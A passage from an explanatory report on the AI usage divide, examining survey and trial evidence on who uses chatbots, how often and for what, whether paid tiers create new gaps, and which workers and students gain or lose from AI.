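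Over the previous year, the number of ChatGPT users had grown by 43% in high-income countries and 37% in lower-middle-income ones. High-income countries gained about 60% of all new users, and the poorest countries gained 0.3%. A person with little schooling in Austria can start using a chatbot on a phone they already own, which may be why the gap there is smaller than the internet gap once was. In countries where many people are still offline, they need internet access first.

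## How often, for what and with which tools people use AI

Most surveys count both someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe in three months and a lawyer who drafts contracts with one every day as AI users. This difference in use is part of the second-level divide. People may also differ in the quality of the AI they use, because companies offer one version of a chatbot for free and sell a better one.

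### Daily use

In the United States, 24% of adults used a chatbot daily in February 2026 and 4% used one almost constantly, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026).

Much of the age gap in daily chatbot use is because older people are less likely to use chatbots at all. People under 30 are more than four times as likely as people 65 and over to use one daily, but among chatbot users they are only about one and a half times as likely to do so (about 47% versus 30%). Daily use is most common among chatbot users aged 30 to 49, at about 56%.

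The gap by income looks much wider, at least at work. The polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,365 workers in the UK and 1,754 in the US in February and March 2026 for the Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens*. More than 60% of the best-paid workers used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners.

Focaldata (2026) reports that fewer than one in five of all workers used AI daily. If 16% of workers outside the best-paid group did, that group, whose rate was above 60%, can make up at most about 9% of workers, or fewer than 400 of the people surveyed. The poll therefore compares a small, highly paid group with most of the workforce.

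Part of the gap in daily use between high and lower earners is also a first-level divide, in whether people have used AI at work at all. Focaldata found that 65% of workers had used AI in their job at least once. That average would fit, for example, 90% of high earners and 62% of lower earners having done so. In that case, about 67% of the high earners who had used AI would be daily users, compared with 26% of the lower earners who had. The ratio would fall from nearly 4 to about 2.6, still a large difference among people who all have access.

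The Financial Times' *Will AI widen inequality between workers?*, a newsletter about the same poll, gives higher figures, with about a quarter of UK workers and almost a third of US workers using AI on any given workday. Both sets of figures can be right, because someone who uses AI two days a week counts as a user on those days but not as a daily user.

The main differences in the poll were between occupations. Lawyers, accountants and software developers used AI at similar rates whether junior or senior, and much more than lower-paid people in the same industries. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, told the Financial Times that personal computer use had followed the same pattern and evened out as computers became widespread. He said he would worry more if the AI gap took a decade or two to close. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, rejected the idea that the tools are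 democratising, because using them requires some education, quantitative skill and familiarity with computers and coding.

Official American figures show a smaller gap by education. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers in a March 2026 survey had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. Among those users, 75% of those with a bachelor's degree had used it at work in the previous week, compared with 62% of those with some college and 59% of those with a high school education or less.

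A 16-point difference among users adds to the larger difference in who uses AI at all. In late 2025, NORC found that 74% of graduates and 38% of people with no education beyond high school used AI at work. Multiplying these rates by the Census Bureau's shares of users who had used AI in the previous week gives about 56% and 22%. Graduates would be 1.9 times as likely to use AI at work, but 2.5 times as likely to use it in a given week. The calculation is rough because the two surveys defined use differently.

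Among workers who use AI for their jobs, men also use it more often than women. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 30% of these men and 17% of these women had used it every day in the previous week, while nearly equal shares, 29% of men and 32% of women, had not used it that week.

### What people use AI for

About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common use in Pew's survey. A quarter or less use them for fun, for making images or for medical advice, and 13% use them to get news. The Census Bureau found that 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 25% of those with some college and 16% of those with a high school education or less. Some of this gap comes from differences in jobs, since graduates have more reports to read.

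The most direct evidence on how social status relates to what people use AI for comes from *The AI Gap* (2025) by Bassignana, Curry and Hovy, which Ford and Ford summarise. Bassignana and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults in the US and UK and collected 6,482 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. People of higher socioeconomic status used chatbots more often, and more for writing, coding, data analysis and professional tasks. People of lower status used them more for entertainment and general knowledge.

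This is close to what DiMaggio and Hargittai predicted for the internet. Ford and Ford infer that lower-status users get less productive value from AI, but the prompts alone are not enough evidence for that. These users may have jobs in which AI is of little use, so they could be using it sensibly for what they need. If participants chose which old prompts to hand over, they may also have left out some kinds, such as private ones.

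Comparisons between countries show the opposite pattern. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that people used Claude for coursework most in the countries with the lowest income per head, and for personal matters most in rich countries. Daepp and Slaughter found much the same for Microsoft's chatbot. Both patterns can hold because most users in poor countries are still early adopters, who are often students and professionals.

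### How many purposes

People can also differ in breadth of use, the number of purposes they use AI for. Ford and Ford measured it with the June 2025 Census survey, which listed seven purposes. Households that used AI had used it for 2.4 of them on average. The most common was finding facts (36% of all respondents), followed by brainstorming (23%), work projects (21%) and creative tasks (20%). Only 5% had used AI for something they would otherwise have hired someone to do.

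Ford and Ford then modelled breadth of use among the 4,564 respondents in households that used AI, controlling for the same traits as in their model of who uses AI. The table shows the differences that remained.

| Group | Number of purposes, compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| No college | baseline |
| Some college | 17% more |
| Bachelor's degree | 21% more |
| Graduate degree | 26% more |
| Income under $25,000 | baseline |
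| $25,000 to $34,999 | 16% more, not significant |
| $35,000 to $149,999 (four brackets) | 0% to 5% more, not significant |
| $150,000 or more | 16% more |
| Aged 18 to 29 | baseline |
| Aged 30 to 39 | 14% fewer |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 21% fewer |
| Aged 50 to 59 | 29% fewer |
| Aged 60 or over (two brackets) | 42% fewer |

These percentages differ from those in Ford and Ford, who model the logarithm of the number of purposes and read the coefficients directly as percentages. For people in their sixties, they report a coefficient of −0.54 as about 54% fewer purposes. The correct figure is 42% fewer than young users, because e^−0.54 is 0.58. For small coefficients the two readings are nearly the same.

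Ford and Ford conclude that income affects whether a household uses AI at all, but hardly affects how broadly it uses AI. This holds for most of the income range, but not for the richest households, whose 16% lead in breadth of use is almost as large as the lead of people with some college over those with none. The difference between the effects of the highest income and a graduate degree could also be due to chance. The conclusion that education matters more than income is therefore reasonable but not firm.

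The differences are also modest in absolute terms. The average is 2.4 purposes, so a difference of a quarter is roughly half a purpose. The question covered everyone in the household, so a family with a student, an office worker and a keen cook would mark several purposes even if each person had only one. The number of purposes is also a poor guide to how much someone depends on AI, since a programmer who uses it all day but only for work projects would mark just one.

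### Training and purposeful use in Italy

Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025, including 1,533 who had used a chatbot in the past year. These users had tried an average of 5.7 of the 24 activities listed, most often getting explanations (52%), generating images (46%) and writing emails (46%). Men typically used chatbots for six activities and women for four. People aged 65 and over typically used them for three, compared with six for people under 55. The number of activities varied little with education, but 60% of graduates' activities were for work or study, compared with 44% of everyone else's.

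Users also rated how often they used chatbots for six broader purposes, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (weekly). Savoldi and colleagues considered learning, creating content and seeking ideas the uses most likely to build skills or output, and considered looking up information and chatting for leisure more passive. They then used regressions to see what predicted each kind of use, controlling for age, gender, education and social status.

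AI training was the most consistent predictor of the productive uses. People with some training used chatbots more often for learning, creating content and seeking ideas, but no more often for looking up information or for leisure. People over 54 used them less for creating content and seeking ideas, while those 65 and over used them more for looking up information. Women used chatbots significantly less often than men for five of the six purposes, with the widest gap in problem-solving. But women devoted a larger share of their activities to work or study, 60% compared with 52% for men.

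One reason for caution about the training result is that Savoldi and colleagues counted online tutorials and other self-directed learning as training, so keen users may have sought training out.

Respondents also chose to take part, after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging groups or in newspapers, and 69% were graduates, far more than in Italy as a whole. Savoldi and colleagues argue that this makes their findings conservative, because a less educated sample would show wider gaps. That is plausible for the overall level of skill, but comparisons between groups are less reliable, since people without degrees who volunteer for a survey about chatbots may be unusually keen on them. Savoldi and colleagues tested whether weighting by age, gender and region changed the results, but they did not weight by education, the trait on which the sample differs most from the population.

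The division into productive and passive uses is a judgement, and Savoldi and colleagues call it exploratory. Retrieving information, such as what a blood test means, may be worth more to a person than having AI polish a dozen emails.

Other evidence on training has similar problems. The Financial Times reports that company training was the biggest driver of AI use in its poll, though only 14% of workers had received formal training from their employer. But employers have most reason to train people whose jobs already involve AI, so the training may not have caused the use. Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, told the newspaper that a Google session for UK workers in 2025 tripled daily use among women over 55. An intervention is better evidence than a poll, but tripling could be a small increase in percentage points if few of the women used AI daily before.

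### Skill and experience

Early in the internet's history, Hargittai measured skill by watching people search for things online. Nobody has published a comparable test of AI skill across a whole population. In the Italian survey, users rated their own ability to recognise a chatbot's errors on a scale from −2 to +2. Those under 35 rated it at 0.54 and those 65 and over at −0.10. The oldest users were the least confident, though they relied on chatbots for information more than others did. Knowing English may also help. Some respondents thought chatbots' answers were more reliable in English, and 56.5% of graduates used English with chatbots, compared with 38.2% of other users.

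For a report published in March 2026, Anthropic sampled Claude conversations from one week in February and had Claude label each as successful or not. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 10% higher than that of newer users, a difference of about 5 percentage points.

Experienced users might bring easier requests, so Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company. The difference fell to about 3 points. It was 4 points when Anthropic also held constant the Claude model, the type of use and the user's country. The remaining difference has at least three possible explanations.

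With practice, people may learn how much background to give Claude, which requests work and when to question an answer. Consistent with this, people who had used Claude for longer more often refined a piece of work over several exchanges and less often handed over a whole task in one instruction.

Early users may instead have been better from the start, since many were probably programmers or other professionals. Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each request, and found that this rose by almost a year for every year since the user had signed up. Using a chatbot for a year is unlikely to improve people's writing by that much, so much of the rise probably reflects who signed up early, though people may also ask harder questions as they gain confidence.

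Less successful users may also have stopped using Claude. Suppose that half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 40%, for an average of 50%. If half of the less successful group quits within six months and nobody else does, the average among those who remain is about 53%. The success rate has risen by about 3 points, the size of Anthropic's within-task difference, although nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, which arises because its data do not include people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude.

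The result is good evidence that experienced users do somewhat better, but weak evidence that experience is the reason. Anthropic does not know its users' education, occupation or experience with other chatbots, so it cannot control for them. A newcomer to Claude may have used ChatGPT for three years, which would make the measured effect of experience too small. Requests within the same task can also differ in difficulty, and Claude's labels may be biased towards people who state their aims clearly. Researchers could separate learning from the other explanations by following the same people from their first conversation, including those who stop using Claude.

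If people get better at AI by using it, groups that started late could catch up, but if early users were more capable to begin with, time alone will not close the gap.

Anthropic's January report also found that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the requests, so someone who writes like a university graduate usually gets an answer pitched at graduates. Anthropic takes this as a sign that countries with more educated populations may benefit more from AI than other countries with the same share of users. This pattern would widen inequality if the simpler answers were also less useful or less complete. But a simple answer may be what the person wanted, and the same professor might write an elaborate request about a grant application and a plain one about the weather. A better test would put the same problem to Claude in simple and in sophisticated language and compare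 the quality of the advice.

### Free and paid versions

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer free chatbots with limits on use, and charge for higher limits and extra features. According to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, in 2026 ChatGPT cost $8 a month for a plan with more messages, $20 for a faster one with early access to new features, and $100 for the most expensive. Claude cost $17 a month for more use and a better memory, and $100 for a higher plan. Anthropic's paying customers can choose among all its models, including Opus, its most capable class.

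Few households pay for generative AI. The bank PNC found from its card data that about 2% of households subscribed to a generative AI service, compared with roughly 25% that paid for streaming. The Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) puts the figure at about 3% for that bank's customers, with the typical paying household spending $20 a month. Each bank counted only its own customers, so neither figure is a national estimate.

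PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) divides the bank's customers into three equal groups by income.

| Income group | Households paying, January 2025 | Households paying, January 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.2% | 0.6% | 173% |
| Middle third | 0.5% | 1.3% | 180% |
| Upper third | 1.2% | 3.0% | 153% |

PNC describes the gap between the upper and lower thirds as widening, and it more than doubled, from 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. But subscriptions grew proportionally faster in the lower third, so the ratio between the two groups' subscription rates fell slightly. The upper third was still five times as likely to pay as the lower third and contained about 60% of all paying households.

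Other card data show a smaller gap between income groups. *AI Goes Mainstream as Adoption Doubles Yet the Income Spread Widens*, from the data company Consumer Edge, reports that in early 2026 between 2.4% and 3.7% of people paid for AI in each income group below $150,000, compared with about 5% above it. On these figures, the richest group was only about twice as likely to pay as the lowest. The sources agree that high earners are more likely to pay, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

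Surveys give much higher figures for paid use. *AI Is Moving Beyond Free*, from the market research firm Parks Associates, found that 22% of consumers in US households with internet access said they used a paid version of an AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, up from 15% at the end of 2024. Parks Associates notes that some of them may have access through an employer. The banks may also miss some payments. Bank of America identifies AI services by merchant name, so it could overlook a subscription bought through a phone's app store or as part of a larger software package.

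### Whether price is a new access gap

A $20 monthly charge adds up to $240 a year, which is about 1% of a household income of $25,000 and less than 0.2% of an income of $150,000. If the free versions were much worse, or their limits stopped people in the middle of their work, price would create a new first-level divide within AI. Heavy users, who would also gain the most practice, are the most likely to reach the limits.

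So far, the evidence suggests that this divide is small among consumers. Even in PNC's upper third, 97% of households did not pay, though most could presumably afford to. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, argues that the free versions are good enough for many people and reports that 87% of surveyed students used free accounts. A woman who paid $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together also told Michigan Public (2026) that free AI would do for most people. Paying customers do not always choose the strongest model either. Only 51% of paid use on Claude's consumer site involved Opus (55% for computing tasks and 45% for educational ones), though some users may have avoided it to stay within their limits.

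Free versions have also improved greatly, as the scores of OpenAI's free models on the Korean university entrance exam showed. A person who pays nothing can therefore have a better tool than a subscriber had a few years before. That helps with most everyday tasks, but it helps less when people compete for a job or a contract, because the subscriber's tool has improved too. Van Dijk and Hacker made the same point about information in general.

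AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software, could make price more important. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many smaller requests to the model, so each job takes more computing than a short chat. This gives companies a reason to limit free use. Parks Associates also expects providers to look harder for ways to charge as more powerful models raise their costs. If agents do much more for people than chatbots and free access to them remains limited, the gap between paying and non-paying users would grow even if free chatbots kept improving.

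Among Bank of America customers, the median household that pays for AI spent 10.4% more in February 2026 than a year earlier. The share of paying households that spent $21 to $40 a month has grown by half since 2024, and about 7% spent more than $100. Paying households may be buying more AI, so higher spending does not mean that the same service costs more. It does suggest that the gap between the most committed users and users of the free version is widening.

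Employers may affect who uses paid AI more than household budgets do. The bank figures leave out subscriptions that companies and universities buy for their staff and students, which may explain much of the gap between Parks Associates' 22% and the banks' 2% or 3%. Office workers are the most likely to get these subscriptions because AI is useful for more of their work. A graduate in an office may therefore use a paid version every day without paying for it, while a shop assistant would have to buy it. Cheaper consumer plans would reduce that difference, but they would not give the shop assistant the practice that comes from using AI at work.

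## Who gains from using AI

Differences in who uses AI, and how, add to inequality only if using it benefits people. Researchers have looked for benefits in productivity, earnings and learning, with conflicting results.

### Studies in which weaker workers gained most

The first studies of generative AI at work suggested that it would narrow gaps between workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 technical support agents whose company introduced an assistant based on a GPT model. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more customer problems per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled gained the most. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT also made people faster and better at writing tasks, particularly the less skilled.

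The Chinese retailer Alibaba later ran a large randomised experiment on the same kind of work (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). The company gave a random group of its customer service agents an assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and drafted a solution, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. The agents dealt with returns, refunds and repairs, often handling several chats at once.

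Agents with the assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got higher ratings from customers. But customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

Ni and colleagues sorted agents into five groups by their ratings before the experiment. The lower-rated groups gained the most in ratings and saved the most time. Some low-rated agents would have improved anyway, because a run of bad ratings is partly bad luck, but random assignment accounts for this by allowing a comparison with low-rated agents who didn't have the assistant. The top fifth got worse ratings than they would have had without the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. When these agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly, perhaps because it interrupted routines that already worked well.

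The gap between strong and weak agents narrowed partly because the strong ones got worse. A company could avoid that decline by letting its best agents work without the AI assistant.

These studies also compare people who do the same job and have the same tool. They show that AI can narrow the gap between a good and a bad support agent, but they don't show whether it narrows the gap between support agents and lawyers. Gaps between jobs like these account for much more of the inequality in pay, and AI's effect on them depends on how much it helps in each job.

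### When stronger workers gain more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a business assistant powered by GPT-4. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, and it may have made those that had been doing well perform over 15% better.

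With those effects, a weak business earning 100 a week would earn about 90, and a strong one earning 300 would earn about 345. The strong business would go from earning three times as much as the weak one to nearly four times as much.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. For example, two shopkeepers might both get ten suggestions, and the more successful one might know which two would suit her customers. The estimates for each group are less certain than the difference between them, and the gain for strong businesses could be smaller than 15%. Even so, this is good evidence that AI does not always help the weakest most.

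The education think tank FutureEd reports that students became less motivated to learn in a trial where researchers gave their teachers an AI assistant for tasks such as lesson plans and classroom materials. The harm was greatest among students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial, and those students also scored lower on standardised final exams. Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania, who led the study, thinks teachers may have used AI to avoid doing the work themselves.

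These results probably differ from the call centre results because the tasks require more judgement. A support agent's AI assistant handles a narrow range of problems, and its suggested answers are usually fit to send. A business owner or teacher has to decide whether general advice fits a particular shop or class, and people who are already good at the job do that better. Ni and colleagues also cite work by Dell'Acqua and others, who found that people performed worse when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. Workers who can recognise such tasks are likely to avoid that loss.

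All of these workplace tools rely on models from 2023 or earlier, so it is an open question whether weaker workers still gain most from the models of 2025 and 2026. The little evidence available comes from users' own accounts. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in which both high and low earners reported large gains. Low earners often said they gained because AI let them take on tasks they could not do before. Because the survey covered only Claude users, it would have included few people who had found Claude useless.

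AI agents could help weaker workers, who would no longer need to do each task well themselves. But Bailey points out that managing agents requires writing clearly, planning and checking results, and that people with more education and income tend to have these skills already.

### Why equal gains are not enough

Even if every user gained the same amount, groups in which a smaller share of people use AI would gain less on average. A group's average benefit is the share of its members who use AI multiplied by the average gain per user. In Ford and Ford's analysis of the June 2025 Census data, 70.6% of college graduates and 41.9% of people who never went to college lived in households that used AI. At those rates, users who never went to college would each need to gain about 1.7 times as much as users with degrees for the groups' average benefits to match.

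The table uses an assumed gain of 10 units for each graduate who uses AI. The units could be hours saved in a year or a percentage increase in output.

| Gain per user without college | Average gain, all graduates | Average gain, all people without college |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the same as graduates) | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 13 (1.3 times as much) | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 16.9 (1.7 times as much) | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 (twice as much) | 7.1 | 8.4 |

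In the second row, AI narrows the gap among users, because those without college gain 30% more than graduates. But it widens the gap between the two groups once non-users are included. An experiment that gives everyone the same tool can detect only the first effect.

Users without a degree could conceivably gain the required 1.7 times as much each as graduates. In Alibaba's experiment, the lowest-rated agents gained and the highest-rated lost. But those agents all did the same job, while graduates and non-graduates mostly do different jobs. The required factor is also larger at work. NORC's rates of 74% for graduates and 38% for non-graduates imply a factor of about 1.9, which rises to about 2.5 if only people who use AI for work in a given week are counted.

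The required factor is even larger when gains are measured in dollars. Suppose AI raises output by some percentage, pay rises by the same percentage, and graduates earn $80,000 and people without college $40,000. A 10% gain is then worth $8,000 to a graduate and $4,000 to someone without college. Because a smaller share of people without college use AI, those who do would need a percentage gain 3.4 times as large as graduates' for the two groups to gain the same number of dollars on average. Jobs where AI can do more also already pay better. Bailey cites an Anthropic analysis in which workers in the occupations most exposed to AI earned 47% more on average than those in the least exposed.

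These factors will fall if use spreads. If 95% of the leading group and 85% of the lagging group used AI, users in the lagging group would need to gain only 1.1 times as much as users in the leading group for the two groups to benefit equally. An equalising effect of the size seen in call centres could easily be enough. The calculation leaves out people who benefit or lose without using AI themselves, such as customers who pay lower prices or translators whose clients switch to a chatbot.

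### How much people say they gain

Self-reports suggest that well-off users gain the most. Bailey reports that among AI users in the June 2025 Census survey, 53% of those with incomes above $150,000 said AI made them more productive, compared with 30% of those with incomes below $25,000. So did 52% of users with a bachelor's degree and 31% of those with only a high school diploma. College graduates were about four times as likely to say that AI had already changed their field of work (21% against 5.1%).

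The richest group is about 3.2 times as likely as the poorest to have felt more productive with AI among all adults, compared with 1.8 times among users, because fewer people with low incomes use AI. The figures for all adults are about 41% in the richest group and 13% in the poorest, calculated by multiplying the shares of users who felt more productive by Bailey's rates of use (77% and 42%).

This doesn't mean that AI is 3.2 times as valuable to the rich. People with low incomes are more likely to be retired or out of work, and a pensioner who gets a useful recipe from a chatbot has little reason to say it made her more productive. The question also measures how many people felt any gain, not how large it was.

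Many people cannot tell whether they have gained. When Brookings asked a sample of all adults whether AI had raised their productivity in daily tasks, 19% said it had, and only 4% said it had done so significantly. More than half (53%) were unsure or said the question did not apply to them, and this share was 68% among people who had not finished high school. Among graduates, only 28% reported a gain.

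In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how much longer the work would have taken without it. A quarter said less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and another 15% more than four. A tenth had saved no time, and 3% had needed extra time. If people in the group above four hours saved six on average, the mean saving was about two hours, or 5% of a 40-hour week. These figures rest on respondents' guesses, and people tend to guess in favour of a tool they have chosen to use.

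### Earnings in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) repeated their survey of Danish workers in the same 11 occupations in late 2024 and got answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to tax and other official records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT.

One study compared the change in chatbot users' earnings since chatbots arrived with the change in similar non-users' earnings, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If users earned 5% more than non-users before ChatGPT and still do, the method correctly finds no effect, while a simple comparison of their pay would suggest one. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have changed in the same way without chatbots.

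Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings, hours and hourly wages, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They found no effect in any single occupation, or even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

One reason may be that most chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks for their employer, as 85% said they did. If a worker on a monthly salary finishes a report an hour early and starts the next one, the extra output benefits the employer or customers first. Most workers in the 11 occupations also negotiate their pay once a year, so any gains had little time to reach them. A self-employed person would keep more of the gain, or bear more of the loss, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did.

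However, users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since chatbots arrived, most often moving into IT support or office work, which don't require formal qualifications. Those who moved tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. This is encouraging for people without degrees, because it suggests that AI can make up for some of the expertise they used to need to get a job.

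The earnings gain among AI users who changed occupation is less certain than the finding of no average effect. People often change occupation for better pay, even without AI, and most of the workers they were compared with did not change occupation. Ambitious people may also be quicker to try a chatbot and to look for a new job. Too few users moved to change the average much. If 4 in every 100 users had moved and gained 12 percentage points each, average earnings among users would have risen by only about half a percentage point.

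Employers' actions seem to matter more to how much workers say they gain. Where employers did nothing about chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use and also provided a chatbot and training, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Employers probably make these efforts where AI is most useful, which would explain some of the difference. But pay did not rise for workers with this support either.

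Humlum and Vestergaard also examined whether AI had harmed young workers. Employment of early-career workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI in both the United States and Denmark. In the Danish data, however, it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

The Danish results are good evidence that, by the end of 2024, office workers who did not use chatbots had not lost pay relative to colleagues who did. They are weaker evidence about inequality as a whole. The sample includes no cleaners or drivers, so the study cannot show whether office workers' pay is growing faster than theirs. Comparing users with non-users could also miss a rise or fall in pay that AI caused across a whole occupation. The records end before companies began to use AI agents widely.

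### Trials in schools and universities

Education could shape inequality for longer than a year or two of office work, because what children learn affects what they earn as adults. Four randomised trials reported in 2026 reached very different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested a chatbot that teachers in Sierra Leone used in ordinary maths lessons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the education charity Khan Academy's AI tutor, in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested a tutor built into course websites at the University of Maryland. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that instructors designed themselves.

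The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 60th from the bottom.

| Trial | Students | What they used | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone | Gemini in half of maths lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 |
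| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools | Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo, over two years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates at one US university | GPT-4o tutor for one term | −0.37 |
| Li and colleagues | About 7,200 students at 19 universities | Tools designed by their own instructors | +0.26 to +0.32 |

In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced a topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Google, which makes Gemini, hired an outside organisation to write the tests. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The gain was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation a pupil started above the average, so a pupil who started one standard deviation above gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06.

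Google suspects that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held back the weaker pupils, and notes that new educational technology often widens gaps in achievement. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, however, and a gain as large as the trial's equals more than a year of normal progress in poorer countries. If schools there adopted Gemini and schools in rich countries gained less from it, the gap between countries could shrink even as gaps within classes grew.

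The Tennessee trial covered only pupils who were behind, so it tests whether an AI tutor helps the people who most need one. They could use Khanmigo free during compulsory sessions, and it was designed to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. Of these pupils, 96% tried it, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. A mathematical question or a step of reasoning appeared in 14.5% of messages.

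Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the small gains probably came from the extra practice, since pupils gain about as much from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Asking for help is a skill, and pupils who are lost often can't say what they don't understand. A tutor that responds only to questions could therefore benefit confident pupils most, even if all pupils have equal access to it for free.

At the University of Maryland, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.29 standard deviations across all the courses in the trial, and by 0.37 when Liu and colleagues compared only sections of the same course. The estimated loss was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not gone to university as among other students. Students with the weakest school records generally used the tutor more than those with better ones, so greater use by a disadvantaged group did not show that the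 group was catching up.

About 74% of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% involved practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for comments on the student's own work. Students with access also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, which probably count towards the grade in many courses. Some of the fall in grades could therefore reflect missing work rather than lost understanding. The study randomised only 30 instructors, so chance differences between them could also have affected the result.

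Li and colleagues gave students in-person exams without AI, so their positive result is easier to interpret as learning. They think it came from letting instructors fit the tools to their own classes. This may be right, but Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they chose the tutor's course materials and could set it to teach or to coach. Instructors who agree to build their own AI tools may also be unusually committed to making them work. The trial had too few classes to show which designs helped most. One instructor said some students used the tool a lot while the rest used it once.

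Who gains from using AI varies between studies. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who learned a new topic with AI gained 0.25 standard deviations over those who learned without it. The gain was mostly among middling students and remained a week later. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the Maryland trial with another in which a little AI-powered practice seemed to help struggling middle school pupils.

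### If heavy use can harm

The largest study of students who use AI without a teacher's plan found that most of them learned less. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in a Chinese county over 30 months. By June 2025, about 80% of them used AI. Six months after students started using it, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly exams taken without AI had fallen by 20%.

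The losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who finished their homework faster than any non-user and still got high marks, which suggests they were handing it over to AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. High-achieving pupils lost more than others, so AI may have narrowed the gap in exam results in this county by lowering top pupils' scores.

Pupils in this study chose when to start using AI, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. Losing interest in school could by itself lead a pupil to start using AI for homework, rush the work and do worse in exams. The estimated loss in monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations, or around half that when calculated in the more usual way. Even the smaller figure is about twice the gain from good one-to-one tutoring, which is a reason to suspect that something besides AI contributed.

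A randomised experiment in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm. Restrictions don't always help, though. In a study of 334 university students, *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke found that students did better with an AI tutor, and better still when they could use it from the start than when they had to read alone first. Those students were preparing for an exam with a reward for good results, so they had a reason to learn the material, whereas pupils doing homework have a reason to finish it.

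If some kinds of use do harm, closing the gap in use can widen the gap in benefit. Suppose a pupil who uses AI as a tutor gains 0.25 standard deviations and one who uses it to avoid homework loses 0.5. Suppose also that 80% of pupils with well-educated parents use AI, 60% of them as a tutor, while 50% of other pupils use AI, 30% of them as a tutor. The average pupil then loses 0.04 standard deviations in the first group and 0.14 in the second. If a campaign raised use in the second group to 80% without changing how those pupils use AI, their average loss would grow to 0.22.

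These figures are invented, and it is not clear that disadvantaged pupils are more likely to use AI to avoid work. In the Chinese data, AI users who spent a normal amount of time on homework had not been better students beforehand. But first-generation students at Maryland had larger losses, which suggests that disadvantaged students might be more at risk. Strömberg and colleagues found that the loss from five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, which suggests that pupils or their teachers are learning to avoid some of the harm.

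## Whether the AI divide is a distinct layer of inequality

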